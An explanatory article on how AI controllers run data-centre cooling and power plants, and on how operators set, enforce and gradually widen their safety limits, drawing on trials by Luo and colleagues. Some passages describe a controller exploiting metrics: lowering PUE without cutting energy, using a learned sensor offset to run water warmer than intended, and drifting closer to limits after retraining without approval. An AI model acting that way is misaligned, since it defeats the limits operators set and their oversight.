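# Loosening the limits on AI control of data-centre cooling and power

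## How data centres are cooled, powered and controlled

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. In some data centres, a learning system, or AI controller, now sets the water temperatures, flows and fan speeds of the cooling plant, or manages how much power the servers may draw. Operators tend to start the controller inside limits, called its operating envelope, that are much tighter than the equipment could tolerate. They may later widen these limits one step at a time so that the controller can find cheaper ways to run the equipment. It is hard to know what evidence should justify each step and what to do when a step turns out badly.

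Few operators have published an answer. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, an annual industry survey, report that the few organisations with experience of AI built for data centres are slow to share results, for fear of giving away an advantage. Academic work doesn't fill the gap. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, counted 28 studies of control methods and found that 18 went no further than simulation, while 5 reached physical hardware or a production site. (They worked from abstracts, so the counts are rough.)

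*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the fullest public accounts of a learning system controlling a live cooling plant. It describes trials at a university and at a complex of shops and flats. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane, adapted a method that Google had already used to control cooling directly in its own data centres. The cooling plants at both sites have the same main parts as those in a water-cooled data centre, though a data centre's heat load is usually steadier.

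### From chip to outside air

Almost all the electricity a server draws turns into heat, which has to be removed from the building. In an air-cooled hall, fans pull cool air through the servers, and the warm exhaust passes over a coil of pipes full of chilled water. The coil cools the air and warms the water, which flows to a chiller, in effect a large refrigerator. Inside the chiller, a refrigerant boils as it absorbs the water's heat. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the water in a second loop, and the vapour gives up its heat to that loop as it condenses.

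The second loop carries the condenser water. Pumps send it to an outdoor cooling tower, where fans draw air through the water as it falls. Some of the water evaporates, and the rest returns to the chiller at a lower temperature. The tower has to remove more heat than the servers produce, because the compressor's work also heats the condenser water.

Evaporation cannot cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. The drier the air, the further this is below the air temperature. Real cooling towers leave the water somewhat warmer than the wet-bulb temperature, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) assumes a gap of 4 °C. When the weather is cold enough, some plants switch off the compressors and use outside air to remove the heat, which is called free cooling.

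Some sites have only part of this chain. In an August 2026 company post, Meta describes older, air-cooled halls and newer AI halls where a mixture of water and glycol runs through the server hardware in a closed loop. The closed-loop design has faster dynamics, which create problems of their own.

### From the grid to the rack

Electricity arrives at high voltage and a substation steps it down. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026) describes a generic design for planning studies in which a site consists of repeating power blocks. Each block has a transformer that steps the supply down to low voltage, a switchboard, a standby generator, and a transfer switch that selects between grid and generator. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which has batteries, and through distribution units that split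 it among the racks. Breakers along the way open when a circuit carries more current than it safely can. The paper's 100 MW example needs forty blocks, with 160 UPS modules and 480 distribution units. In *EasyRider* (2026), the voltage falls from 13.8 kV at the utility connection to about 1 V at the processor.

When the grid fails, the batteries take over at once and last until the generator is running. The generator then powers the site until the grid returns. In the generic design, the UPS feeds the critical computing load, so the servers can keep producing heat for a short time while the chillers have no power.

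Protection equipment makes these switches automatically. On 10 July 2024, after a fault on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia, data centres moved about 1.5 GW of demand onto their own backup systems (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026, *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*).

Power is also lost as heat at every conversion. Mughees and colleagues put the losses at 2–3% in site distribution, 2–4% in the UPS, 4–6% in the rack's power supplies and 8–12% in the voltage regulators beside the chip. Together, these losses stop roughly 15–23% of the power bound for a chip from reaching it. Some designers want fewer conversion steps. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a shift towards direct-current distribution inside the hall, and batteries in the racks that can replace the central UPS.

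### Power usage effectiveness

The industry usually measures this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment over the same period. A facility with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0.

A site whose servers draw 10 MW, with another 2 MW going to cooling and 0.5 MW to electrical losses and lighting, has a PUE of 12.5 / 10 = 1.25. A better controller that cut the cooling power by 10% would save 0.2 MW, or about 1,750 MWh over a year. The PUE would fall to 1.23 and the total electricity bill would drop by 1.6%.

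Donnellan and colleagues report an average PUE of 1.52 across 644 responses in 2026. Large new sites have lower PUEs, and Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average of 1.36 when it gives larger facilities more weight. The share of energy used for overhead is 1 − 1/PUE, so these averages correspond to about 34% and 26%.

Cooling is only part of that overhead, and published figures for its share vary. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Energy demand from AI* that cooling uses from about 7% of a data centre's electricity at efficient hyperscale sites (the very large ones that cloud companies run) to over 30% at less efficient enterprise sites. The International Institute of Refrigeration gives a range of 30% to 55% in *AI set to drive doubling of electricity demand from data centres*. A site that used 55% of its electricity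 for cooling would have at most 45% left for computing, and so a PUE of at least 2.2. Such sites may exist, but that PUE is far above the current average, so the IEA's range looks like the better guide.

A controller rewarded for lowering PUE can do so without reducing total energy consumption. Warmer hall air saves cooling energy, but it can make the fans inside the servers spin faster, and the power they use counts as computing load.

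### Who decides what

Three layers of control run this machinery. The lowest layer consists of fast loops, each of which holds one quantity at a target value, called the setpoint. If a chiller's setpoint is 7 °C, its loop continually adjusts the compressor so that water leaves the chiller at 7 °C. The loop does not test whether 7 °C is a sensible setpoint.

The middle layer, the rule-based sequence (or "sequence of operations" in the trade), makes that choice. It is a set of fixed rules for choosing setpoints and switching machines on and off, written by engineers from experience and basic physics. Both layers run in the local controller, the on-site system that can operate the plant without AI.

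An AI controller goes on top. It reads the sensors, works out a set of setpoints and sends them to the local controller in place of the ones the rules would have chosen. In the trials that Luo and colleagues ran, this happened every five minutes, and the local controller could check and alter each instruction before any equipment acted on it. The AI controller had twelve decisions to make at one of the two sites:

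| Decision | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature leaving each of three chillers | 40–52 °F (4–11 °C) |
| Cooling-tower water temperature | 40–100 °F (4–38 °C) |
| Condenser-water flow | 700–5,400 gallons a minute |
| Pressure difference driving the chilled water | 12.5–20 psi |
| Chilled-water temperature in free cooling | 42–52 °F (6–11 °C) |
| Number of chillers in mechanical cooling, and in free cooling | 0–3 each |
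| Number of cooling towers, condenser-water pumps and chilled-water pumps | 1–3 each |

Data-centre systems are usually given a similar list of controls, plus the hall's fan speeds. However, the learned model did not make all twelve decisions itself. No chiller was supposed to start or stop more than once in two hours, so choosing how many to run required looking two hours ahead, but the model forecast only fifteen minutes ahead. The team wrote rules by hand for that decision. They also did not let the system choose the order in which the chillers take turns, since it changes only every few weeks and affects wear just as slowly. The table includes no controls for the fast loops or for the power chain's breakers, transfer switches and generators.

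Most operators would not let AI control equipment, even within limits. Donnellan and colleagues found that 31% of respondents would trust an adequately trained AI to adjust settings such as cooling setpoints within pre-defined ranges, down from 35% in 2025. Only 16% would let it change how mechanical and electrical equipment is configured. The question did not specify the type of AI, so some of the distrust may be about chatbots.

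### Why there is energy to save

Fixed rules handle trade-offs coarsely, and condenser-water temperature is probably the clearest example. Colder condenser water narrows the temperature gap the compressor has to bridge, so the chiller draws less power. But the tower fans must run faster to make the water colder, and fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a fan running 20% faster draws about 73% more power. *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses this cubic relation for both hall and tower fans.

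Suppose, for illustration, that cooling the condenser water by one degree saves the chiller 24 kW, and that the tower fans draw 10 kW at half speed and 80 kW at full speed. Raising the fans from half speed to 70% adds 17 kW. If that cools the water by one degree, the plant saves 7 kW overall. Raising them to 90% for a second degree adds another 31 kW but saves only 24 kW at the chiller, so total power rises. On a humid evening, when the water is already close to the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest the tower can cool it to, even the first step might gain only half a degree. It would then save 12 kW at the chiller, less than the 17 kW of extra fan power. A heavier load changes the best fan speed again, because each degree saves more at the chiller but the tower has more heat to reject.

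At one of the trial sites, the rule-based sequence held the condenser-water setpoint constant. Luo and colleagues compared moments with similar weather and load, and found that the AI controller chose lower setpoints on average and that total plant power was also lower. The AI and the rules ran each site on alternate days for three months, and the AI's overall energy savings were about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Savings were larger in cool weather and at light loads, since the controller has fewer options when the machines are near full capacity.

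*Co-optimize condenser water temperature and cooling tower fan using high-fidelity synthetic data* (Shen, Singh and Mehmani, 2025) reports the same pattern for a 34-storey New York building, with savings of 8% in June and 3% in a hotter July. This evidence is weaker because the authors work for a building-software company and calculated what better settings would have saved without running the building on them. Their chiller model was right on average to within 1%, but individual readings scattered around it by about 20%, much more than the 3% saving claimed for July.

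### Learning to run the plant

Reinforcement learning is a way of finding good decisions from experience. The system observes a state (the sensor readings), takes an action (a set of setpoints) and receives a reward, and it gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. Luo and colleagues defined the reward as the negative of the plant's energy use over five minutes.

Model predictive control, or predictive control for short, uses a model of the plant to forecast the results of different sequences of settings. The controller picks the cheapest sequence that stays within the limits, applies only the first settings in it, then repeats the process with fresh readings.

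The two methods overlap in practice. Luo and colleagues preferred reinforcement learning partly because it does not require a detailed physics model of each building, but their system also predicts the results of up to 100,000 candidate actions before it picks one. Meta built a physics-based simulator and trained its reinforcement-learning system there to avoid experimenting on a live hall. The company claims that a pilot then cut supply-fan energy use by 20% on average and water use by 4%, and that it has since extended the approach to its air-cooled sites.

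### Savings near the limits

Many energy savings come from reducing margin, such as by running warmer chilled water, slower fans or one fewer pump. Each of these changes brings the plant closer to a temperature or flow limit, so a controller rewarded for saving energy will tend to move towards those limits. Some settings are most efficient away from the extremes, however, and the best condenser-water temperature is often somewhere in the middle of its range.

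Luo and colleagues give the example of an AI controller that was trying to run the main supply water as warm as its upper limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C) allowed. The sensors inside the chillers read 2 °F higher than the main sensor. The controller had learned this difference, so it set the chillers to 47 °F and the main sensor read 45 °F. The team counts this as an improvement, and it did save energy. But the limit applied only to the main sensor's reading, so if that sensor was the one out of calibration, the water was 2 °F warmer than the building's managers meant to allow.

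The data are also sparsest in this region. A rule-based sequence picks the same settings whenever the same conditions recur, so years of its logs may contain almost nothing about other settings. Models that Luo and colleagues trained on such logs often predicted energy use from the conditions alone, without using the setpoints. These predictions scored well but were useless for choosing an action. The team eventually discarded the old logs and trained only on data from the AI controller's own operation, although there was only about a tenth as much of it.

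An untested controller is least reliable near the limits, where mistakes do the most damage and where much of the saving is available. Tight limits reduce the risk, but they also prevent the controller from producing the data that would show whether it could safely run any closer.

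## Setting the first limits

An operator setting the first limits for an AI controller usually has existing limits to work from. Server makers, industry guidelines and customer contracts already restrict the temperature of the air entering the servers, and the controller's limits have to satisfy all of these restrictions.

### Temperature, humidity and pressure

The industry usually refers to the thermal guidelines of ASHRAE, the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers. A presentation by ASHRAE (2015) defines three ranges. Manufacturers design equipment to work anywhere in the allowable range. They advise staying within the narrower recommended range for high reliability, low server power use and full performance. Each site adopts its own operating range, and the AI controller's envelope normally lies inside it.

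Van Geet and Sickinger (2024), in *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design*, give the figures from the fifth edition of the guidelines, which ASHRAE published in 2021:

| Equipment class | Recommended | Allowable | Allowable relative humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 18–27 °C | 15–32 °C | 8–80% |
| A2 | 18–27 °C | 10–35 °C | 8–80% |
| A3 | 18–27 °C | 5–40 °C | 8–85% |
| A4 | 18–27 °C | 5–45 °C | 8–90% |

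The first edition of ASHRAE's temperature guidelines, in 2004, recommended 20–25 °C, and ASHRAE widened this to 18–27 °C in 2008. The fifth edition added class H1, for densely packed air-cooled hardware, with a recommended range of only 18–22 °C (ASHRAE Journal, 2022). In a letter of January 2025, ASHRAE still gave 27 °C as the general recommended maximum (ASHRAE, 2025). According to ASHRAE's *Data Center Resource Page*, a frequently updated online subscription encyclopedia is replacing the printed books, so an operator should check the figures in the encyclopedia before setting a limit.

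The allowable range is a poor target for normal running. Van Geet and Sickinger point out that manufacturers test equipment in this range for function, not reliability. DCD's *The common misconceptions of using the ASHRAE thermal guidelines*, to which two officers of the ASHRAE committee contributed, adds that servers may turn on power- and heat-management features in this range. Staying within the recommended range also leaves a buffer for events such as a cooling failure. A controller that held a hall of A1 servers at 31 °C would stay within their rating but use up most of that buffer before anything went wrong.

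Some operators run their data centres warmer than ASHRAE recommends. Its 2025 letter cites published reports of a Facebook data centre at 29.4 °C and a Microsoft site in Dublin at 35 °C. The letter advises against a general move to higher temperatures, and quotes the guidelines' condition that a site should first collect data and understand how its systems interact. Operators should also check what the servers' warranties require.

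ASHRAE Journal gives a recommended maximum relative humidity of 70% if test strips of silver and copper corrode slowly enough in the hall's air, and 50% if they do not. The recommended dew point, the temperature at which moisture starts to condense, is between −9 °C and 15 °C. A controller that changes the air temperature can change which humidity limit it is closest to. At 27 °C, air with a dew point of 15 °C has a relative humidity of about 48%, so rising humidity reaches the dew-point limit first. At 18 °C, the same dew point corresponds to a relative humidity of about 83%, so rising humidity reaches the 70% limit first.

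Air pressure matters where walls and doors enclose the cold aisle, the space from which servers draw air. If the cooling unit supplies less air than the server fans pull through, pressure in the aisle drops and warm room air leaks in. In a 2018 laboratory study, Tradat, Puvvadi and colleagues kept the aisle's pressure between 0 and 0.5 pascals above the room's before each test, to show that the air supply matched the servers' demand.

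Contracts can set stricter limits than these. Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, discusses how ASHRAE's advice to run close to 27 °C challenges existing service-level agreements. If a contract promises a maximum of 25 °C, then 25 °C is the hard limit, even though the servers would tolerate more. In a hall with mixed equipment, the most sensitive class sets the limit.

### The starting margin

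Suppose an operator decides that the air entering the servers must never exceed 27 °C. The AI controller needs a lower limit than that, for three reasons. A sensor may read low, so that the air is warmer than it appears. The controller's forecast of the sensor reading may also be too low. And if the site takes control away from the AI and returns it to the rule-based sequence, which is called a handback, the air may continue to warm while the plant responds. In the worst case these errors add up:

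highest true temperature = forecast + prediction error + sensor error + overshoot during handback

The operator wants this total to stay at or below the hard limit, so the highest forecast the controller may accept is:

AI limit = hard limit − sensor error − allowance for prediction error − overshoot during handback

With illustrative values of 0.5 °C, 0.8 °C and 1.0 °C, the limit is 27 − 0.5 − 0.8 − 1.0 = 24.7 °C.

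Adding the three worst-case errors is the better choice for a first limit because the errors are not independent. A bad forecast is one of the more likely reasons for a handback, and the overshoot probably follows most handbacks made near the limit. All three errors will still seldom peak together. If they were independent and random, an engineer could take the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.4 °C, and set the limit at 25.6 °C.

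Van Geet and Sickinger suggest holding ordinary halls at 77–79 °F (25–26 °C) to leave room for error below 80 °F, a margin of 0.6–1.7 °C. The example's margin is larger, at 2.3 °C. Most of the difference could come from its allowances for a learned forecast and a handback, which a fixed setpoint doesn't need.

Each term needs a measurement from the site. The sensors that Tradat and colleagues placed in front of the servers were accurate to about 0.3 °C, but the servers' built-in inlet sensors could be off by much more. On one server model, the built-in sensor reached 42 °C in a test that ended when the separate sensors averaged about 32 °C. Warm air had flowed back to the built-in sensor through an empty power-supply bay. Even the 2 °F (1.1 °C) disagreement between water sensors in the trials by Luo and colleagues is more than twice the sensor allowance in the example.

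The prediction allowance should cover nearly all forecast errors seen in similar conditions, because many forecasts will miss by more than the average error. The operator can measure the overshoot by deliberately handing back control while the temperature is well below the hard limit and recording how far it rises.

ASHRAE's ranges apply to air at the server intakes, and some intakes are warmer than others, so a limit on the hall's average temperature could leave individual servers too hot. Van Geet and Sickinger recommend controlling the supply air according to the most demanding intake rather than the air returning to the cooling units.

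### Time after a loss of cooling

A margin of 2.3 °C covers small errors but says little about a complete loss of cooling. What matters then is ride-through time, which is how long the hall stays below its hard limit. If no heat leaves the hall, a heat load P warms it by P/C degrees every second, where C is the hall's effective heat capacity, the energy needed to warm it by one degree. The time to reach the limit is the remaining temperature difference divided by that rate:

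t = C × (T_limit − T_now) / P

When cooling stops, a hall with C = 40 MJ/K and P = 1 MW warms by one degree every 40 seconds. If its emergency limit is 32 °C, the top of the A1 allowable range, it reaches that limit in 400 seconds from 22 °C and in 280 seconds from 25 °C. Running three degrees warmer cuts the emergency time by 30%, although 25 °C is well inside the recommended range and would not set off an alarm.

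The formula also gives a limit for normal running. If the chillers need five minutes to restart, the hall must start at least 300 / 40 = 7.5 °C below the emergency limit, which means no warmer than 24.5 °C. This is stricter than the 24.7 °C from the margin calculation, so the operator should use 24.5 °C, or less to allow for sensor error. If the servers' load rises to 1.2 MW, the same calculation gives 23 °C, so a temperature that is safe at night may be too warm at a busy time of day.

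C is the hardest value to estimate. The 4,000 cubic metres of air in a hall store only about 4.8 MJ/K. The rest of the 40 MJ/K would have to come from the racks, the floor, the walls and any cold water still circulating, which absorb heat at different speeds. The formula treats them all as one body at one temperature. It also leaves out the extra heat that the server fans produce as the air warms.

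Tradat and colleagues tested a cooling failure in a 215 m² laboratory hall where the servers drew 88 kW. They supplied air at 15 °C, turned off the cooling unit's blower and waited for the average server inlet temperature to approach 32 °C. They restored the blower after 46 minutes when the cold aisle stayed closed, and after 25 minutes when they opened the aisle's doors five minutes into the failure.

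If the inlets started near 15 °C, these times imply effective heat capacities of about 14 MJ/K and 8 MJ/K for the same room. With the doors closed, the servers kept pulling cool air from under the raised floor, but with the doors open they drew in warm room air. C therefore depends on how the air moves as well as on what is in the room.

Other halls heat up much faster. Upsite's *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures*, a vendor's article, cites a Dell paper by David Moss on halls with a density of 150 watts per square foot, roughly four times that of the laboratory. Lowering the supply air from 77 °F to 65 °F (25 °C to 18 °C) bought only about 45 seconds before the average inlet reached 95 °F (35 °C). The formula turns these results into comparable rates:

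| Case | Time to warm by 1 °C |
|---|---|
| Worked example | 40 seconds |
| Laboratory, aisle closed | about 160 seconds |
| Laboratory, doors opened after five minutes | about 90 seconds |
| Moss's figures, 150 watts per square foot | about 7 seconds |

Upsite concludes that ceiling height, metal surfaces, containment and density have more effect on how fast temperatures rise than colder supply air does. Moss's figures make this plausible. Colder air always gains some time, but an extra 45 seconds helps only if cooling returns during that time. A site that restores cooling in 20 seconds would be safe at either supply temperature, and one that needs ten minutes would overheat at both. The operator has to compare the ride-through time with the site's measured restart time. If the margin is small, the site may need fans and pumps on battery power before it can run warmer.

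Researchers disagree about whether closed aisles slow warming when cooling fails. A white paper by Lin, Zhang and VanGilder from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, lists aisle containment among the trends that may speed up warming, along with higher density, warmer supply air and cooling plant with little spare capacity. *Chip to Chiller Experimental Cooling Failure Analysis* (2016) found higher processor temperatures and fan speeds when cooling failed in a closed aisle. Tradat and colleagues found that processors warmed more slowly with the aisle closed, and suggest that the result depends on the type of server. They also found that the servers' own inlet sensors gave a ride-through time 32% shorter than separate sensors did, so the choice of sensor can matter as much as several degrees of setpoint.

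The chilled water warms just as unevenly. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, by the engineering consultancy Cundall, compares a simulation of a chilled-water network with a live mains-loss test from October 2025. The chillers closest to the load received warmer water sooner than those in the middle of the ring, a difference that a single value of C would miss. The formula is good enough for comparing setpoints, but only a site test can show how many seconds are available.

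### Limits on how the plant runs

Temperature limits alone would leave a controller free to damage the plant or remove its spare capacity. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a very simple simulated task in which a learning system chooses how many chillers to run, with no limits. The best policy is to run none, since that uses the least energy. A second task adds a hard limit that requires one or two of the three chillers to run, and the best policy is then to run one.

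Real sites need many more rules. Luo and colleagues worked with 59 limits on actions and 24 on outcomes. An action limit restricts what the controller may command, and software can guarantee it. An outcome limit restricts what the sensors later read, which the controller can only predict. The main kinds are:

| Limit | Purpose | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Range of each setpoint | Keeps commands within what the equipment can carry out | Action |
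| Size of each change | Reduces wear and gives the fast control loops time to settle | Action |
| Time between chiller starts | Protects motors and compressors | Action |
| Minimum number of machines running | Maintains cooling if one fails | Action |
| Minimum water flow | Carries heat away and keeps chillers from freezing | Outcome |
| Pressure difference | Ensures that air or water reaches the furthest equipment | Outcome |
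| Air temperature, water temperature and humidity | Protects servers and meets contracts | Outcome |

Some limits have to apply to each part of the plant separately. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory has three active water loops in parallel, one of which carries about half the flow. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* models this system and requires the water returning from each loop to stay below the equipment's temperature limit. One loop could overheat even if the total flow stayed within its limit.

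Designers can also discourage an action without forbidding it. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a study of an Australian university, reduces the controller's reward when it switches chillers often. The controller learns to switch less, but it may still switch often if the energy saving outweighs the penalty. Luo and colleagues applied a fixed two-hour rule. A fixed rule is more suitable when a manufacturer specifies a minimum time between starts, because no energy saving justifies starting sooner.

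Keeping a spare machine running is the limit that conflicts most directly with saving energy, though it does not always increase energy use. At one of the sites in Luo and colleagues' trials, two chillers used more power than one when the cooling load was about 200 tons (700 kW of heat), but less than one at 800 tons (2.8 MW). A rule that always keeps two chillers running would therefore waste energy only at the lighter load. Running a spare fan or pump often saves energy too. In theory, two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed and use a quarter of the power.

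### What tight limits cost

Every degree of margin uses some extra energy. ENERGY STAR's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use* estimates that warmer inlet air saves up to 4% of cooling costs per degree. At that rate, the 2.3 °C margin in the example would forgo savings of up to 9%, or 17% if the guidance means Fahrenheit, which it doesn't specify. The saving shrinks at higher temperatures because server fans speed up. Van Geet and Sickinger give the example of a server whose fans run 30% faster when the inlet air rises from 77 °F to 91 °F (25 °C to 33 °C), which more than doubles their power. They still expect the cooling savings to exceed the extra fan power in most cases.

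Two studies of Frontier by the same researchers show how much the choice of limits can matter. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, replayed a year of operating records with small changes to the settings. They let the supply water warm by at most 1.5 °C, under a fixed cap, and kept the flow in every loop to at least 90% of its recorded level. They also rejected changes that removed too little heat. Limits like these would suit a first stage of AI control because they keep the plant close to conditions in which it has already run.

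Under the tight limits, the replay recovered up to 96% of the identified excess energy, but this doesn't show that the limits gave up little in savings. Jadhav and Liu measured the excess against a model of how the plant usually ran, and it came to only about 85 MWh a year. That is roughly 1–2% of the annual energy use of Frontier's cooling and other supporting equipment, which draws 0.5–1.1 MW. The replay also kept the temperature of the returning water fixed when it reduced the flow, although less water carrying the same heat would come back warmer.

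*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* compares the plant's operation with what the equipment could tolerate, and finds much larger potential savings. Frontier's pumps ran at fixed speeds that changed with the season, and on average moved 2.9 times as much water as was needed, according to the model, to stay within its temperature limits. In simulation, adjusting the flow alone saved 20.4%, and adjusting both flow and supply temperature saved 30.1%. Under the usual cubic relation between flow and pump power, a 10% cut in flow saves 27% of the pump's power, while a cut to the minimum safe flow would save about 96%. A floor at 90% of normal flow is therefore a sensible first limit, but keeping it there would forgo most of the possible savings in pump power.

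Limits on how quickly pumps and temperatures could change reduced the saving much less, from 30.1% to 27.8%. This is a simulated result for one unusual plant, but it suggests that an operator can keep changes slow for a long time and look for savings by widening other limits first.

Tight limits can also make the plant run badly. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, combinations of action limits sometimes left the controller with no permitted action. For example, if a site requires two chillers to run, each with at least 1,000 gallons of water a minute, and someone else caps the total at 1,800, no setting satisfies both rules. The managers in the trials could tell whether a situation was acceptable when they saw it, but they had never needed to write down every rule in advance. One rule set a temperature limit using six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the managers.

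Limiting how fast the controller can change a setpoint can be a hazard when the plant needs to react quickly. If the controller may move a setpoint by only 0.2 °C every five minutes, lowering it by 2 °C takes 50 minutes, which may be too long when the servers' load is rising. The operator can avoid this by letting the controller move away from a hard limit faster than towards it.

Margins can also use up almost the whole envelope. For class H1 hardware, the example's margin would lower the 22 °C maximum to 19.7 °C. If the operator also applied the sensor and prediction allowances to the 18 °C minimum, raising it to 19.3 °C, the controller would have a range of only 0.4 °C. It would bring almost no benefit, and might turn equipment up and down continually to stay within that range. Such a hall would need better sensors and a better forecast before AI control could be useful.

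Some of the outcome limits in the trials were so tight that the rule-based sequence broke them too, and Luo and colleagues had to revise those limits with Trane. An operator can catch many such mistakes by checking the proposed limits against past operating records before the AI takes control. If the plant regularly broke a limit while running well under the existing rules, the limit is probably too tight or the sensor is wrong.

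## How limits are enforced on each action

Once an operator has written down the limits, software has to apply them to every instruction the AI controller sends. Action limits are simple to enforce. If chiller setpoints must stay between 40 °F and 52 °F (4–11 °C), the software never offers 53 °F as an option. For an outcome limit, the software has to forecast the sensor reading each possible action would produce and reject actions whose forecasts are too high or too low.

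Luo and colleagues give a step-by-step description of one way to do this. Their software guaranteed that all 59 action limits were met, but the controller could occasionally break the 24 outcome limits. An occasional breach may be tolerable in a shopping centre, where it makes the building slightly warm, but a data centre's hard limits allow no breaches.

### The two trials

In both trials, the AI controller and the rule-based sequence ran the plant on alternate days. The team ignored the first two hours after each switch, so that one controller's effects did not count towards the other's results. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load.

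Engineers had tuned the rule-based sequence beforehand, so the savings of about 9% and 13% might have been larger compared with an ordinary plant. Savings grew over the months in the trial for which the team plotted them. This may be because the controller learned a better model, but the team also fixed software during the trial, and the weather turned cooler.

Luo and colleagues report that in one of the trials the AI controller kept within the outcome limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based sequence did. Some breaches came from the overly tight limits mentioned earlier. The team had no time to test the safeguards one by one, so the results describe the whole system and don't show how many breaches the forecasts prevented.

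The paper dates from 2022. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses it as the main case for commercial cooling, but counts it as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. The survey also does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues adapted their algorithm from the one in those data centres, which is reasonable evidence about the method, but they give no figures on how often the data-centre version broke its limits.

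### From 100,000 actions to one

Every five minutes, the software builds a list of possible actions. With only four values for each temperature, flow and pressure setting, the twelve decisions combine into about 10 million actions, and the controller has to choose one within a minute. The software therefore applies the action limits while it builds the list, filling in one setting at a time and dropping any partial combination that breaks a limit. It also tries more values close to the current setting than far from it.

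About 100,000 actions remain, all within the action limits. If there are more, the software keeps a random sample of them, which may leave out the best action but still contains only permitted ones.

Ten neural networks then forecast the results of each action. Each network takes in 50 sensor readings and the 12 decisions, and produces 25 forecasts, one for energy use and one for each outcome limit. For an upper limit, the network forecasts the highest reading over the next fifteen minutes. The networks have the same structure but start from different random weights and receive the training data in different orders. Their forecasts tend to differ most for actions unlike those in the training data.

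The software calculates the average of the ten forecasts, μ, and their standard deviation, σ. It keeps the action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where u is the limit and α sets how heavily the spread between the networks counts. The trials used α = 1. Suppose two actions would warm the supply water to slightly different temperatures:

| Forecast, μ ± σ | μ + σ | Limit u = 45 °F | Limit u = 46 °F |
|---|---|---|---|
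| 44.2 ± 0.5 °F | 44.7 °F | Keep | Keep |
| 44.6 ± 0.7 °F | 45.3 °F | Drop | Keep |

With the limit u at 45 °F, the second action fails even though its average forecast is below the limit. Raising u to 46 °F allows both actions. Warmer water usually takes less energy to produce, so the controller would then probably choose the second action.

The software chooses among the remaining actions by adding ασ, which is α times the forecast's spread, to each energy forecast and picking the lowest total. If α is 1, an action with a forecast of 400 kW and a spread of 30 kW totals 430 kW, so the software would instead pick one with a forecast of 410 kW and a spread of 10 kW, which totals 420 kW. In about 5% of decisions the controller explores instead, but only among actions that have passed the same checks. If no action passes, the rule-based sequence takes over.

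How close the controller can get to the limit u depends on α and the spread σ. With α = 2, the first action in the table would score 45.2 °F and fail at the lower limit. Training the networks on more data can shrink σ. If σ for the second action fell from 0.7 to 0.3 °F, the action would score 44.9 °F and pass, and the plant would run warmer although nobody had approved a change. An operator should therefore treat α as part of the operating envelope, and check after each retraining whether the controller has moved closer to its limits.

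The spread also covers only part of the safety margin. In the earlier example, with a hard limit of 27 °C, ασ could replace the 0.8 °C allowance for prediction error if site records showed it was large enough. The operator would still have to subtract the allowances for sensor error and overshoot during handback, which gives u = 25.5 °C.

### How the forecasts can fail

Luo and colleagues say that their method satisfies the outcome limits only if the prediction model is correct. The spread between the ten networks' predictions gives some protection against a bad model, but it can be much smaller than their actual error. All ten learn from the same sensors and the same days of operation, so they can all make the same mistake.

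The ten networks' forecasts can also be close together when the reading is hard to predict. Training minimises each network's squared error, which pushes its forecast towards the average of the readings that followed similar actions. With enough data, the forecasts would nearly coincide even if changes in weather or load made the readings vary by a degree. An action with a forecast exactly at the limit could then pass, although about half of the resulting readings would exceed the limit.

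Even if σ described the forecast errors accurately and the errors were normally distributed, a margin of one standard deviation would cover about 84% of them. A controller that always chose actions at the edge of the permitted range would exceed the limit after about 46 of its 288 decisions a day. An operator can check the real coverage by comparing past values of μ + ασ with the readings that followed, and raise α if too many readings were higher.

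The forecasts should be checked on the actions the controller chose, because choosing the cheapest action tends to favour actions whose forecasts are wrong. If 50,000 of the candidate actions were unsafe and the forecasts wrongly passed 1% of them, 500 unsafe actions would stay on the list. Many would look cheap because they let the water get too warm. The error on the chosen action could therefore be large even if the average error over all the candidates was small.

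The networks that Luo and colleagues trained on old logs failed in a different way, often making predictions that did not depend on the setpoints. A temperature forecast with this fault would be almost the same for every action, so the filter would accept or reject nearly all of them together.

The team tested each model by taking a recorded moment, changing one setting, and comparing the change in the forecast with what engineering knowledge and past data suggested. In one test, they moved a chiller's setpoint half a degree up and down from 42 °F and checked the predicted effect on energy. They eventually had a few dozen such relationships, and the average error across them became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. In recent work on plant control, Jadhav and Liu describe similar physics-based checks, which require a prediction to move in the right direction when a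 setting changes. Such direction checks can catch a model that predicts cooler servers from less airflow, but they wouldn't catch one that gets the direction right and the size wrong.

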